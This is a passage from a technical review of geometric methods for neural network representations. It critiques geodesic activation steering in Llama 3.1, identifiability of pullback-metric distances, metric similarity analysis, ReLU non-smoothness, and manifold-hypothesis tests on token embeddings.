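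| Weekdays | 7 | 0.0085 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 12 | 0.046 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The encoder's score is about 12 times lower than the better baseline's for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but 1.5 times higher for letters and 2.8 times higher for ages. All four differences are far larger than chance would explain.

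Oozeer and colleagues also measured the probability of the target answer at the end of the path, and the share of in-between answers that became the model's top choice somewhere along it.

| Task | Target at the end, encoder | Target at the end, both baselines | In-between answers, encoder | In-between answers, labelled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.20 | 0.05 | 63% | 37% |
| Months | 0.47 | 0.13 | 50% | 82% |
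| Letters | 0.07 | 0.06 | 28% | 59% |
| Ages | 0.79 | 0.14 | 14% | 95% |

They explain the encoder's poor naturalness on letters and ages by saying that the baselines mostly fail to steer the model, so its outputs stay close to where they started. The tables don't fit this explanation well. On weekdays, the baselines give the target only 5% probability, yet their naturalness scores are much worse than the encoder's. On ages, the labelled curve passes through 95% of the ages in between, so it does move the model.

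Output distances may offer a better explanation, because they level off for ages that are far apart. They therefore give the encoder little information about the order of distant ages, and the shortest path can pass through a mixture of the two end answers without visiting the answers in between. One would expect such a path to produce the 14% figure for ages. Weekdays and months have fewer intermediate answers for a path to miss.

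Oozeer and colleagues also criticise the labelled curve for ages because its outputs travel a total Hellinger distance of 8.1, while the largest possible distance between two distributions is 1. But that limit applies only to the direct distance, and a route that passes through dozens of ages should be much longer.

### Replacing 64 components or all 4,096 numbers

The encoder method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation at each point along the path. The baselines replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the activation from the prompt being steered. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal and say it accounts for part of the encoder's stronger effect on the target answer.

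The amount of the activation that the program replaces probably explains the entire effect at the end of the path. All the methods connect the same two averages, so the final activation depends only on which average the researcher chose and how much of it the program substitutes, not on the shape of the path. Consistent with this, the straight line and the labelled curve give the target the same probability on all four tasks, even though their paths differ. On weekdays, paths under the encoder's metric and under the exact output-based metric both score 0.202. A straight line that replaced all 4,096 numbers would end at the same activation, so it should also score 0.202.

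The paper's main text describes two different rules, but an appendix states that every method uses the same 64-component replacement, which would make the comparison fair. The main text is more likely to be right, because with the same replacement, the encoder paths and the baselines would give the target the same probability at the end, and they don't.

The same difference could explain some or all of the gain in naturalness along the path. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, a straight line with full replacement, but Oozeer and colleagues list it among the most direct follow-ups.

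The earlier study offers a rough hint about the effect of the replacement rule, because its straight-line steering did replace all 4,096 numbers. Its naturalness scores are sums over 50 points, while Oozeer and colleagues define theirs as an integral along the path, which suggests an average. Dividing the earlier scores by 50 gives 0.019 for weekdays and 0.022 for months. On weekdays, the full-space straight line would be much closer to the encoder's 0.0085 than to the 64-component line's 0.101. On months, it would score better than the encoder's 0.046. After the same conversion, the encoder does better on letters and the straight line does better on ages. The prompts and models differ, so this comparison can't replace the missing control, but it makes it plausible that the replacement rule has a large effect.

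Oozeer and colleagues also tested 22 encoders that worked only on the 64 components, 15 for weekdays and 7 for months. They varied the weight on the distance loss and the training distance, which was measured either between outputs or through a neighbour graph. They also tried an ordinary autoencoder with no distance loss. None of the 22 steered the model noticeably better than the straight line. Their naturalness scores were within 0.001 of the straight line's, and the target had the same probability at the end.

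The researchers conclude that the full activation space and the training on outputs are the important factors, but the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the replacement rule. The endpoint probabilities match because the endpoints and the limited replacement are the same, whatever the encoder has learned. Scores along the paths were also almost the same, even though some encoders had learned their training distances much better than others, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.69 on weekdays. Changing 64 components seems to have affected the weekday answers so little that no metric could have made much difference.

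### Why the labelled curve lost its advantage

In the earlier study, the straight line's naturalness score was 2.6 to 3.0 times as high as the labelled curve's. In Oozeer and colleagues' experiments, the curve scored about the same as the straight line on weekdays, slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. The setups differ in several ways.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Oozeer and colleagues |
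|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Weekday prompts | 49 | 1,029 (49 facts, each in 21 phrasings) |
| Replaced along the straight line | All 4,096 numbers | 64 components |
| Replaced along the curve | 64 components | 64 components |
| Reported score | Sum over 50 points | Apparently an average |

The different units can't explain the result, because rescaling the scores leaves the ratio between the curve and the line unchanged. The phrasings are a more likely cause. The 64 components can capture all the variation among 49 prompts, but among 1,029 activations, some of the variation lies outside them, and steering leaves it unchanged. The components may also capture the wording of the question more than the day.

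The model's outputs support this explanation. The most likely next token was a day at only 4% of points along the straight line and 5% along the curve. At the target's average, where steering should work best, the target's probability was 5%. If replacing 64 components barely moves the model towards the right answer even there, the path to that point can't make much difference.

The averages may have another problem, because full replacement raises the target's probability on weekdays only to 20%. The instruction-trained model might often begin its answer with another word, or the average over 21 phrasings might not resemble the activation for any one of them. Running the original 49 prompts through the newer code and then changing one feature of the setup at a time would show which difference matters. The current result suggests that the labelled curve's advantage depends on details of the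 prompts and the intervention, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding.

### What keeps the path near the data?

Searches under the encoder's metric and under the exact output-based metric gave almost identical paths for the weekdays. As discussed earlier, both searches started from the same straight line and used a shortcut that could have kept them near it. The agreement is also suspicious because, in the paper's diagnostic, the encoder's distances had a correlation of only 0.93 with the output distances it was trained on. That is good but far from perfect, so it would be surprising if the two metrics produced strongly curved paths that differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints.

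The share of in-between days that the encoder's path visits is also inconclusive. On the ideal weekday circle, a point moving along the chord from Monday to Thursday is nearest to Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. A straight line could therefore produce the days in order if the model's answer depended only on which day's average was nearest. Straight-line steering didn't behave this way in the earlier study, but that study used different prompts.

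Little in the method would pull a path towards activations that the model normally produces. Like the exact output-based metric, the encoder's metric has thousands of null directions, in which only the ε term adds length. Changing ε doesn't help, because a larger value pulls the path towards a straight line and a smaller one lets it deviate more freely.

Oozeer and colleagues left out GAGA's extra coordinate, which is meant to keep paths near the data. They explain that GAGA's discriminator was designed for generating new samples and didn't help in their pilot experiments. Yet on Sun and colleagues' test surfaces, removing that coordinate made the error at least 13 times as large. The language-model paths may stay reasonable because they start from a straight line between two averages and change little during the search. Measuring each path's distance from the nearest ordinary activations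 would show how close the paths stay to the data.

### Overfitting a metric

A flexible network can reproduce all its training distances and still give a wrong metric between the training points. Suppose the training points are the whole numbers on a line and the required distances are the ordinary ones. The encoder φ(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

φ(x) = x + sin(2πx),

because the sine is zero at every whole number. Both encoders have zero training error. But the pullback length from 0 to 1 is

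∫₀¹ |1 + 2π cos(2πx)| dx ≈ 4.05

for the second encoder, when it should be 1. The encoding overshoots 1, falls below 0 and then rises to 1, and the metric counts all of that movement. The distance loss can't detect the error, because it compares only the encodings of training points.

In many dimensions, a shortest path might go around such a detour. The path's bends would then come from accidents of the encoder's training and have no connection to the language model. The risk is greatest where there are no training examples, which for weekdays includes most of the space between one day's cluster of activations and the next. Most of the 50 points on a steering path probably fall in those gaps.

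The large number of dimensions makes the training data easy to fit. Oozeer and colleagues trained the weekday encoder on 823 activations with 4,096 numbers each. With fewer points than dimensions, the activations are usually linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Even a linear encoder could then send each one to any chosen position, and so match the distances between arbitrary outputs. A low training error alone would be almost no evidence that the encoder has found a real pattern.

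They set aside 206 activations for validation and stopped training when the distance loss on them no longer improved. But each weekday fact appears in 21 phrasings, and the number of activations left for training, 823, is not a multiple of 21, so the split must separate some phrasings of the same fact. If the split was random, nearly every fact in the validation set also appeared in training with different wording. The validation loss would then show that the encoder can handle new phrasings, but testing it on new questions would require keeping all 21 phrasings of each fact on the same side of the split.

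A harder test is to leave out an entire answer, as Sun and colleagues did with a point in time. A researcher could train the encoder without any activations for Wednesday, then check whether the path from Tuesday to Thursday passes near the real Wednesday activations and makes the model answer "Wednesday". Ages would give many more cases, because a researcher could leave out every fifth age and test the path between its neighbours. Success would show that the metric predicts something about states it was not trained on, while failure would suggest that the path between known answers mostly reflects how the encoder interpolates.

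The researcher can also check the metric along the path itself by substituting each of the 50 points into the language model, measuring the actual change in output from one point to the next, and comparing it with the length that the encoder assigns to the same step. If the encoder is accurate, the two should agree up to a constant factor, and large disagreements would show where its metric doesn't match the model's behaviour. This takes only one pass through the model per point for each prompt, which is far less computation than finding the exact metric during the search.

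Another control would be to train a new encoder on shuffled distances. The researcher assigns each activation the output distribution of a different, randomly chosen activation, recomputes the distances and trains the encoder on them. This encoder may match its training distances well, but it should fail on held-out facts. If its steering paths score as well as the original encoder's, the naturalness of the original paths doesn't come from the learned geometry. A straight line with full replacement would then probably have worked too.

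An encoder that passes these tests might still depend on chance, because networks trained from different random initial weights can fit the same distances in different ways. Oozeer and colleagues report results from one random seed per task and suggest repeating the experiment with several seeds as a next step.

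## Do separately trained networks agree on distances?

Training a network twice from different random initial weights usually gives two different latent spaces. If the distance between two inputs changes from one run to the next, it may reflect the run more than the data. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) shows such changes in a model trained on measurements of gene activity in brain cells. Each retraining produced similar clusters of cells, but the distances between the clusters changed considerably.

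### Two decoders for the same data

Suppose one run learns the decoder f(z) = (z, z²) from earlier, for codes between 1 and 3. A second run could give each data point the code w = z² and learn the decoder g(w) = (√w, w). The data point (2, 4) has code 2 in the first run and code 4 in the second, and both decoders reproduce it exactly. If the second run also transforms the first run's distribution of codes by w = z², the two models give the data the same probabilities, so no amount of data could distinguish between them.

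The two runs give different Euclidean distances, though. Three data points have evenly spaced codes 1, 2 and 3 in the first run. In the second run, the same points have codes 1, 4 and 9, with gaps of 3 and 5.

VAE training fixes the distribution of codes, usually as a round Gaussian cloud, which rules out this stretch but still allows many other distortions in two or more dimensions. For example, a training run could rotate each code around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, which leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged. If codes at distance 2 turn 90° further than codes at distance 1, the codes (1, 0) and (2, 0) go from 1 apart to 2.24 apart.

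### Why the stretch cancels

Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distances under the decoder's pullback metric are identifiable, meaning that all models that fit the data with the same distribution agree on them. In the example, the first run's metric is 1 + 4z² and the second run's is 1 + 1/(4w). A small step dz in the first latent space corresponds to dw = 2z dz in the second, where its squared length is

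(1 + 1/(4z²)) · 4z² dz² = (1 + 4z²) dz².

This is also its squared length in the first run. Both runs therefore put the three data points 3.17 and 5.10 apart.

The general argument is the same. Let A be the map from the first latent space to the second, so that decoding z in the first run gives the same result as decoding A(z) in the second. By the chain rule, J₁ = J₂J_A, where J₁ and J₂ are the decoders' Jacobians and J_A is the Jacobian of A. It follows that

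J₁ᵀJ₁ = J_Aᵀ(J₂ᵀJ₂)J_A.

The right-hand side measures a step by mapping it into the second latent space and applying the second run's metric. Every small step has the same length in both runs, and so does every path. Angles, volumes and curvature also agree.

The proof makes four assumptions about smooth decoders:

1. The latent region is closed and bounded.
2. No two codes decode to the same output.
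3. Every small step in latent space changes the output.
4. All the decoders can produce exactly the same set of outputs.

Syrota and colleagues say that diffusion models and normalizing flows (generative models built from invertible steps) satisfy these assumptions. An ordinary VAE can violate the second one.

The fourth assumption is also strong, because real training runs end with slightly different decoders. Small differences in output can change lengths a lot. For example, the curve (z, 0.01 sin 1000z) stays within 0.01 of the straight line (z, 0) but is about 6.5 times as long. The theorem doesn't limit how much distances can differ when two decoders are only nearly the same.

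The result also doesn't cover the output-based metric for a language model, because that metric has thousands of null directions, which violate the second and third assumptions. Adding the small ε term doesn't help, because its contribution depends on the coordinates that a particular run learned.

Syrota and colleagues show that Euclidean distances can be identifiable too, but only if the decoder produces a flat surface. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) applies this constraint to data from individual cells, and uses rank correlations to check how well straight-line distances match geodesic ones. If the data lie on a curved surface, flattening it distorts distances, as it does in flat maps of the Earth.

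*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) describes a narrower exception, which Balestriero and LeCun proved for JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one part of an input from another part. Two JEPAs agree on Euclidean distances between their training points if training also gives the representation equal variance in every direction and reaches its optimum. This holds only for networks trained with the same objective on the same data.

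### Thirty runs compared

To test the theorem, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 copies of a model from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each copy. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their average. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is low when the copies give similar distances.

They did this for a VAE trained on three kinds of handwritten digit, which has two latent dimensions and a decoder that satisfies all four assumptions. They also did it for an ordinary VAE trained on celebrity faces, which has 64 latent dimensions and no guarantee that different codes give different faces.

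Geodesic distances varied less than Euclidean distances in both cases. The paper shows the coefficients as histograms and reports t-statistics of −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces. If the test treated the two sets of 100 coefficients as independent groups, their averages differ by about 1.2 standard deviations for digits and 3.2 for faces. The null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, so the reported p-values of 1.00 mean that the data don't contradict it.

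This is good evidence that geodesic distances are more repeatable, though repeatability is fairly easy to achieve here. A geodesic can't be shorter than the pixel distance between the two decoded images, and every run learns to reproduce the same images. The pixel distance between the original images is the same in every run and can be measured without a network. The length of the decoded straight line would be a more informative baseline. For faces, the straight line and the geodesic produced very similar images, so their lengths may be about equally repeatable.

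The method for finding geodesics may also lower the coefficient of variation by itself. It uses an ensemble of eight decoders and compares the outputs of randomly chosen members at successive points, so the measured length includes disagreement between members as well as movement along the path. If this disagreement adds a similar amount to every distance, the coefficient falls. For example, distances of 1 and 2 in two runs have a coefficient of 0.33, and adding 3 to both reduces it to 0.11. Some of the variation in Euclidean distances might only be a difference in overall scale between runs, which a researcher could remove by dividing each run's distances by their average.

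### Distances to shared anchors

If two networks agree on distances, a researcher can use those distances to translate between their latent spaces. One way is to choose some inputs as anchors and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. With three anchors, each input becomes a list of three numbers, and the lists from the two networks are comparable even if the latent spaces have different coordinates. Moschella and colleagues introduced these "relative representations" in 2023 using cosine similarity, which is the same in both networks if one latent space is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

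In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) replace cosine similarity with a length measured through the decoder. They decode points along the straight latent line from an input to an anchor and add up the distances between successive outputs, without searching for a geodesic. In tests on 100 images from each of two collections, this length ranked pairs of images almost exactly as geodesic distance did, with rank correlations of about 0.99 or higher.

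The shortcut weakens the connection with the theorem. A nonlinear change of coordinates can turn a straight latent line into a curve, so two perfectly matched decoders could still give different lengths. A linear change keeps lines straight, even if it stretches some axes more than others, so the lengths agree. The method tolerates more differences between networks than cosine similarity does, but fewer than true geodesic distances would.

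Yu and colleagues first tried the method on pairs of small autoencoders trained from different initial weights. They encoded 10,000 test images with both and tried to find each image's counterpart in the other latent space. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right image always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It rose from 0.35 with 5 anchors to 0.84 with 10 and 0.998 with 50, and was consistently higher than with cosine similarity. The method also scored higher than a linear map fitted to the anchors alone, although ten anchors are far too few to determine a linear map between two 128-dimensional spaces.

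They then stitched the autoencoders together by feeding one model's codes into the other's decoder. They used five anchors to match up the images, fitted a linear map to the matches and got nearly perfect reconstructions. The two latent spaces must therefore have been close to linear copies of each other, so these autoencoders didn't show much of the nonlinear stretching that the theorem is designed to handle.

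Large image-recognition models have no decoder, so Yu and colleagues trained a small network, called a head, on top of each of four models. Some heads learned to classify images, and others learned to tell each training image apart from all the others. For stitching, the researchers trained a classifier on one model's relative representations and tested it on another's. The table shows their results averaged over five image collections.

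| Distance used | Retrieval score | Stitching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, no head | 0.144 | 62.9% |
| Euclidean distance between class scores | 0.175 | 70.3% |
| Fisher distance between class probabilities | 0.071 | 76.6% |
| Spherical distance, head trained on individual images | 0.447 | 62.9% |

The best distance depends on the task. Class probabilities give the most accurate stitching on average but the worst retrieval, probably because they discard most of what distinguishes two images of the same class. The head trained on individual images triples the retrieval score of cosine similarity but doesn't improve average stitching accuracy. ImageNet, the largest collection, is an exception to the stitching averages. Cosine similarity reached 54.9% there, compared with 50.1% for class probabilities and 47.9% for the individual-image head.

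It's hard to tell how much of the gain over cosine similarity comes from better geometry. The researchers trained the different models' classification heads on the same labels, which tends to make their outputs agree, while the cosine baseline had no head. Since those heads score the same list of classes, a researcher could compare their outputs directly, without anchors. Cosine similarity on the heads' outputs would be a fairer baseline. The method also takes much more computation. Producing the representations for one of the smaller collections took 85 to 90 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for cosine similarity.

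Yu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming two networks learn the same manifold may be too strong. They prefer to assume that the networks learn it up to some limited distortion, but existing theory doesn't yet predict how much.

### Comparing two metrics directly

Metric similarity analysis (MSA) needs no anchors. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, start with two networks that receive inputs from the same manifold. Each network has a pullback metric that gives the length of a small change in the input, measured in its hidden layer. At each input, MSA divides the first network's squared length by the second's and finds the largest and smallest values of this ratio over all directions, λ_max and λ_min. The similarity at that input is

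√(λ_min / λ_max),

and the overall score is the average over inputs.

For example, suppose the first network stretches one direction by 2 and the perpendicular direction by 3, while the second leaves lengths unchanged. The ratios are 4 and 9, so the similarity is √(4/9), or about 0.67. If the second network instead stretched everything by 10, both ratios would shrink by the same factor and the similarity would stay the same.

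Most older scores compare the positions of activations. Procrustes analysis, for example, rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino found a case where this misses a real difference. They trained small networks to sort points on a square into classes. Networks that start with small weights learn features suited to the task (rich learning), while those that start with large weights solve it while staying close to their random starting state (lazy learning).

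The rich and lazy networks were almost identical under Procrustes analysis, but their similarity under MSA was low compared with the variation between random seeds within each group. The pullback metrics explain the low MSA similarity by showing that the rich networks had pulled points towards the centres of their classes and stretched the space near the boundaries, while the lazy networks hadn't.

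MSA also misses some differences between networks. A curve such as the weekday ring has only one direction at each point, so λ_min equals λ_max and any two networks get a perfect score. On a surface, MSA can't detect that one network stretches a region more than another if the extra stretching is equal in all directions. It therefore scores all the density metrics that multiply the identity matrix by a number as identical to the Euclidean metric. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that other ways of comparing the two matrices would also work in MSA, and some of those detect differences in scale.

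They also argue that lengths within the manifold say more about a network's computation than the manifold's position in the surrounding space. That isn't always true, because what later layers compute depends on the activations' positions. For example, cutting the weekday circle between Sunday and Monday and straightening it into a line would preserve every length along the remaining arc. However, a single linear threshold can separate Wednesday from the other six days on the circle but not on the line.

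MSA is also difficult to use in practice because it requires a known manifold of inputs. For photographs, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest studying low-dimensional slices, made for example by interpolating between a few photographs. For a language model, a researcher would have to construct such a slice from embeddings, few of which correspond to real words.

### Depth as a path

The same tools can measure how far apart two layers of one network are. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) treats each layer as a point and the network as a path from the input to the correct answers. The other distances discussed here are between two inputs within one layer.

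To place a layer, they run 1,000 images through the network and compute the inner product of the layer's activations for every pair of images, after centring. They arrange these inner products into one long vector and rescale it to length 1, which puts the layer on a high-dimensional sphere. The distance between two layers is the angle between their vectors. If a layer only rotates or uniformly rescales the previous layer's activations, the distance between the two is zero. The raw pixels and the correct labels also have positions on the sphere, and the shortest path between them is an arc of a great circle.

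Lange and colleagues trained image classifiers of various widths and depths. The paths through the networks' layers approached the labels but strayed far from the shortest route. The angle between successive steps was typically just over 90°, whereas a straight path would give 180°. In flat space, nine equal steps at right angles to one another end only three step lengths from the start. Training made the steps longer but didn't straighten the path, and in wide, shallow networks the turns became sharper. Wider networks took more direct routes.

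It isn't clear whether the networks take detours. Lange and colleagues point out that a path could be short under another metric, or be the most direct one the architecture allows. Their distance is also symmetric, although a function can be much easier to compute than its inverse, so the distance doesn't measure how much computation a layer does.

Later work has replaced the table of inner products with the pullback metric. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used MSA to compare successive layers of an image classifier. They also compared successive moments of image generation in Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, to map how the geometry changes as a picture forms. They mainly wanted to show that MSA works on large models, and this analysis doesn't yet explain how the model composes an image.

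### What agreement proves

Under the identifiability theorem, two networks agree on distances only because their decoders reproduce the same data surface. Anything specific to either network, including how it stretches the latent space, cancels out. An identifiable distance is therefore a good tool for studying the data, such as how cell types are related, but it may reveal little about how a particular network works.

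Agreement also doesn't show that a distance is meaningful. Syrota and colleagues give the extreme example of a distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between all others, which is identifiable but useless. They list the choice of distance in data space among the weaknesses of their approach.

Networks can appear similar even without training. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained a recurrent network and a state-space model to remember a pair of angles. The trained recurrent network was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one under representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks' tables of distances between inputs. MSA did separate the trained state-space model from the untrained one. A comparison between two trained networks should therefore include untrained networks and distances between the raw inputs, to show how much agreement training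 adds.

Agreement beyond those baselines can still come from the training data or the task. Lange and colleagues found that classifiers with different architectures took similar paths when trained on the same images, while the paths of classifiers trained on a different image collection diverged. Two language models could share the weekday ring because they learned from similar text. Only an intervention on the activations could test whether either model uses the ring.

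Disagreement can be more informative about the networks. The rich and lazy networks learned to sort the same points into the same classes but stretched the space between the points differently. At least for that task, a network doesn't need one particular set of distances to give the right answers.

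## Where smoothness fails

A Riemannian metric, by definition, varies smoothly and gives every nonzero step a positive length. Methods that estimate distance from activations also assume that the activations lie on or near a manifold. Each of these assumptions can fail separately. A network's map may have kinks, it may collapse different points onto the same output, or the data may not form a manifold.

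### A fold in the metric

ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a corner at zero. A network built only from ReLUs and linear layers divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear map in each. The decoder

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, ReLU(z₁))

has two regions. It leaves the left half of the plane flat and folds the right half upwards at 45°. On the left, the pullback metric G is the identity. On the right, a step of 1 in z₁ also raises the third output by 1, so its length is √2, and G has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The metric jumps at z₁ = 0.

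A path from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) that crosses the fold at z₂ = y, and is straight on either side, has length

√(1 + y²) + √(2 + (1 − y)²).

The straight line in latent space crosses the fold at y = 0.5 and has length 2.618. The shortest path crosses at y = 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.414, and has length 2.613. It bends at the fold in latent coordinates, but unfolding the decoded sheet would make it straight.

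Lengths still make sense for a map with kinks. The point where a path crosses the fold adds nothing to its length, and steps along the fold have the same length measured from either side because f is continuous. Shortest paths still exist, though they can have corners. But in the standard definitions that *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) collects, the geodesic equation requires a smoothly varying metric because it contains the derivatives of G. Here those derivatives are zero on both sides of the fold and undefined on it. A solver that never lands exactly on the fold would compute only zero derivatives and continue in a straight line.

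The same problem affects searches that minimise a path's energy. Programs usually compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which gives zero for the derivative of G everywhere in a piecewise-linear network. Even a search meant to use the full gradient therefore behaves as if G were fixed. In this example, with many points, it settles on a path that crosses at about y = 0.333, which overshoots the right answer and, to three decimal places, is no shorter than the straight line. Measuring each step by the change in f avoids the error because f doesn't jump.

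Lack of smoothness causes the most trouble for curvature. The decoder (z₁, z₂, |z₁| + |z₂|), which a network can build from ReLUs because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), outputs an upside-down pyramid with four flat faces. The usual formula therefore gives zero curvature wherever it applies. But each face has an angle of 60° at the tip, so the angles there add up to 240°, compared with 360° on a flat sheet. The 120° difference is the pyramid's curvature, and the formula misses it because it is all at the tip, where the formula doesn't apply.

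Smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, remove the kinks. Llama 3.1 uses SiLU, so kinks are not the main worry for the steering experiments described earlier. Some quantities remain uninformative even after smoothing. If a smooth function rounds off the pyramid's edges, the total curvature around the tip stays close to 120°, or 2.09 radians, but halving the width of the rounding roughly quadruples the curvature at the tip. The curvature at a point therefore depends on how sharply the activation function turns. A geodesic solver also needs steps shorter than the width of the rounding, or it will jump over the bend.

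Quantities that need only first derivatives carry over better to ReLU networks. *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023), a retitled version of the magnification study by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, explains that a ReLU network has a flat metric in each region and a magnification factor that changes from one region to the next. The smooth theory doesn't apply directly, so the researchers used GELU for their main image classifier. They saw a similar expansion of space when they repeated the measurement on a 34-layer ReLU network.

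### When a decoder collapses a direction

Decoders, like the output-based metrics of language models, can have null directions. To have none, a decoder must be an immersion, a term *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses in its study of language models' hidden layers. With two latent dimensions, this means the decoder's Jacobian must have rank 2 everywhere.

The decoder f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, ReLU(z₂)) fails this test in half the plane. Changing z₂ has no effect on the output as long as z₂ stays negative. The points (0, −1) and (0, −3) both decode to (0, 0), so the distance between them is zero. The distance from (0, −1) to (3, −1) is 3, but every path on which z₁ rises steadily and z₂ stays negative has that length, so the shortest path is not unique. There is then no useful answer to the question of which latent states lie on it.

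In *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, Benfenati and Marta (2024) extend their earlier theory to ReLU by allowing maps that are non-differentiable on a set of zero volume. They get a proper distance by treating each equivalence class as a single point. In the example, each vertical ray below the axis shrinks to a point. The researcher can then no longer distinguish latent codes on the same ray, but the decoder already maps those codes to the same output.

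Smooth decoders can lose rank too, sometimes only because of the choice of coordinates. The decoder f(r, θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ) turns a radius and an angle into a point in the plane. Its metric has 1 and r² on the diagonal, so at r = 0 changing the angle adds no length. The shortest path from (1, 0) to (1, π) goes in to r = 0, changes angle there and goes back out, with length 2. In the plane this path is an ordinary straight line. The decoder f(z) = (z², z³) has the metric 4z² + 9z⁴, which also falls to zero at z = 0, but there its output has a cusp, a sharp point where the curve reverses direction. A zero eigenvalue alone therefore doesn't show whether the output has a cusp.

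With ε = 0.001, the usual εI term puts the points (0, −1) and (0, −3) 0.063 apart, a distance that again depends only on ε and the latent coordinates. Raval and colleagues also average the metrics of several decoders. Averaging helps more when the decoders collapse different directions, because the average then has full rank. It doesn't help if they all ignore the same latent dimension, which VAEs are prone to do.

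Another option is to use a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, which can't lose rank. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* defines its pullback metrics through such maps, which require both spaces to have the same number of dimensions. For an ordinary decoder, a researcher can at least report the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ along each path before adding ε.

### Counting neighbours

The data may not lie on a manifold at all. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four language models could be a sample from a smooth space without sharp bends. A token's embedding is the fixed vector that the model's first layer looks up for it.

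Their method counts neighbours. The number of points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r on a line, r² on a surface, and rᵈ on a d-dimensional manifold. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is then a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes at some radius, the points do not fit the d-dimensional manifold model at that scale.

One kind of change has an innocent explanation. On a long, narrow strip, small discs lie inside the strip and their area grows as r², but larger discs stick out on both sides and the area inside the strip grows only as r. The slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues allow for this with a more general model called a fibre bundle, in which a space of dimension dim T looks like a lower-dimensional space, of dimension dim S, from further away. Their first theorem says that the count around a point grows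 roughly as

r^(dim T) up to some radius ρ, and then as a constant plus (r − ρ)^(dim S).

On a log-log plot, a fibre bundle can therefore have a slope that falls as the radius grows, but never one that rises.

This gives three tests for each token. Any significant change in slope counts against a manifold. A significant rise counts against a fibre bundle as well, with separate tests for small and large radii. Robinson and colleagues illustrate them with three symbols in GPT-2. The curve for "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The curve for "¢" changes slope at a radius of about 3.9, and the curve for "$" changes at 3.8 and again at 4.0. (None of the three reaches the significance threshold in the full analysis.)

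A rising slope can mean that pieces of different dimension meet. Suppose a long hair stands on a flat sheet, with points spread equally densely along the hair and over the sheet. The number of points inside a ball centred on the hair at height 1 grows with slope 1 until the ball reaches the sheet. The slope then jumps to about 3.6 before falling back towards 2. This shape is not a manifold at the root of the hair, because the hair has one dimension and the sheet has two. Neither piece has dimension 3.6, so only slopes well away from a change are safe to read as dimensions.

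### How many rejections survive?

Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if its p-value was below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true, so about one token in a thousand would fail this test even in a perfectly regular space. With tens of thousands of tokens, that would mean tens of false rejections.

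The lists of rejected tokens in the paper's appendix include p-values up to 0.00099, so the threshold was not lowered to account for the number of tests. The last column below applies the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tokens. The resulting threshold is about 0.000001 for GPT-2 and Pythia and 0.0000016 for Llemma and Mistral.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Expected by chance | Left after correction |
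|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 2 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 1 |

Of the 195 rejections, 7 remain after correction. A more lenient correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, which aims for no more than 5% false discoveries, keeps 15 of the listed tokens. Across the four models, 147 p-values lie between 0.0001 and 0.001, where 148 would be expected by chance, and 48 lie below 0.0001, where 16 would be expected. If the p-values are accurate, roughly 30 tokens out of about 165,000 look irregular, and most of the listed tokens are there by chance.

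A space with even one genuine singularity isn't a manifold, so one convincing token per model is enough to support the global claim. Each model has one. Multiplying the smallest p-value in each model by the number of tokens gives values between 0.0001 and 0.008. But the results don't support the statement in Robinson and colleagues' abstract that the tests reject the null hypothesis frequently.

The evidence against the fibre bundle hypothesis is weaker. Only 23 of the 195 rejections involve a rising slope, and only one of those, for the GPT-2 token "Xan", remains significant after the correction. Robinson and colleagues conclude that three of the four models violate the hypothesis, but after the correction only GPT-2 violates it.

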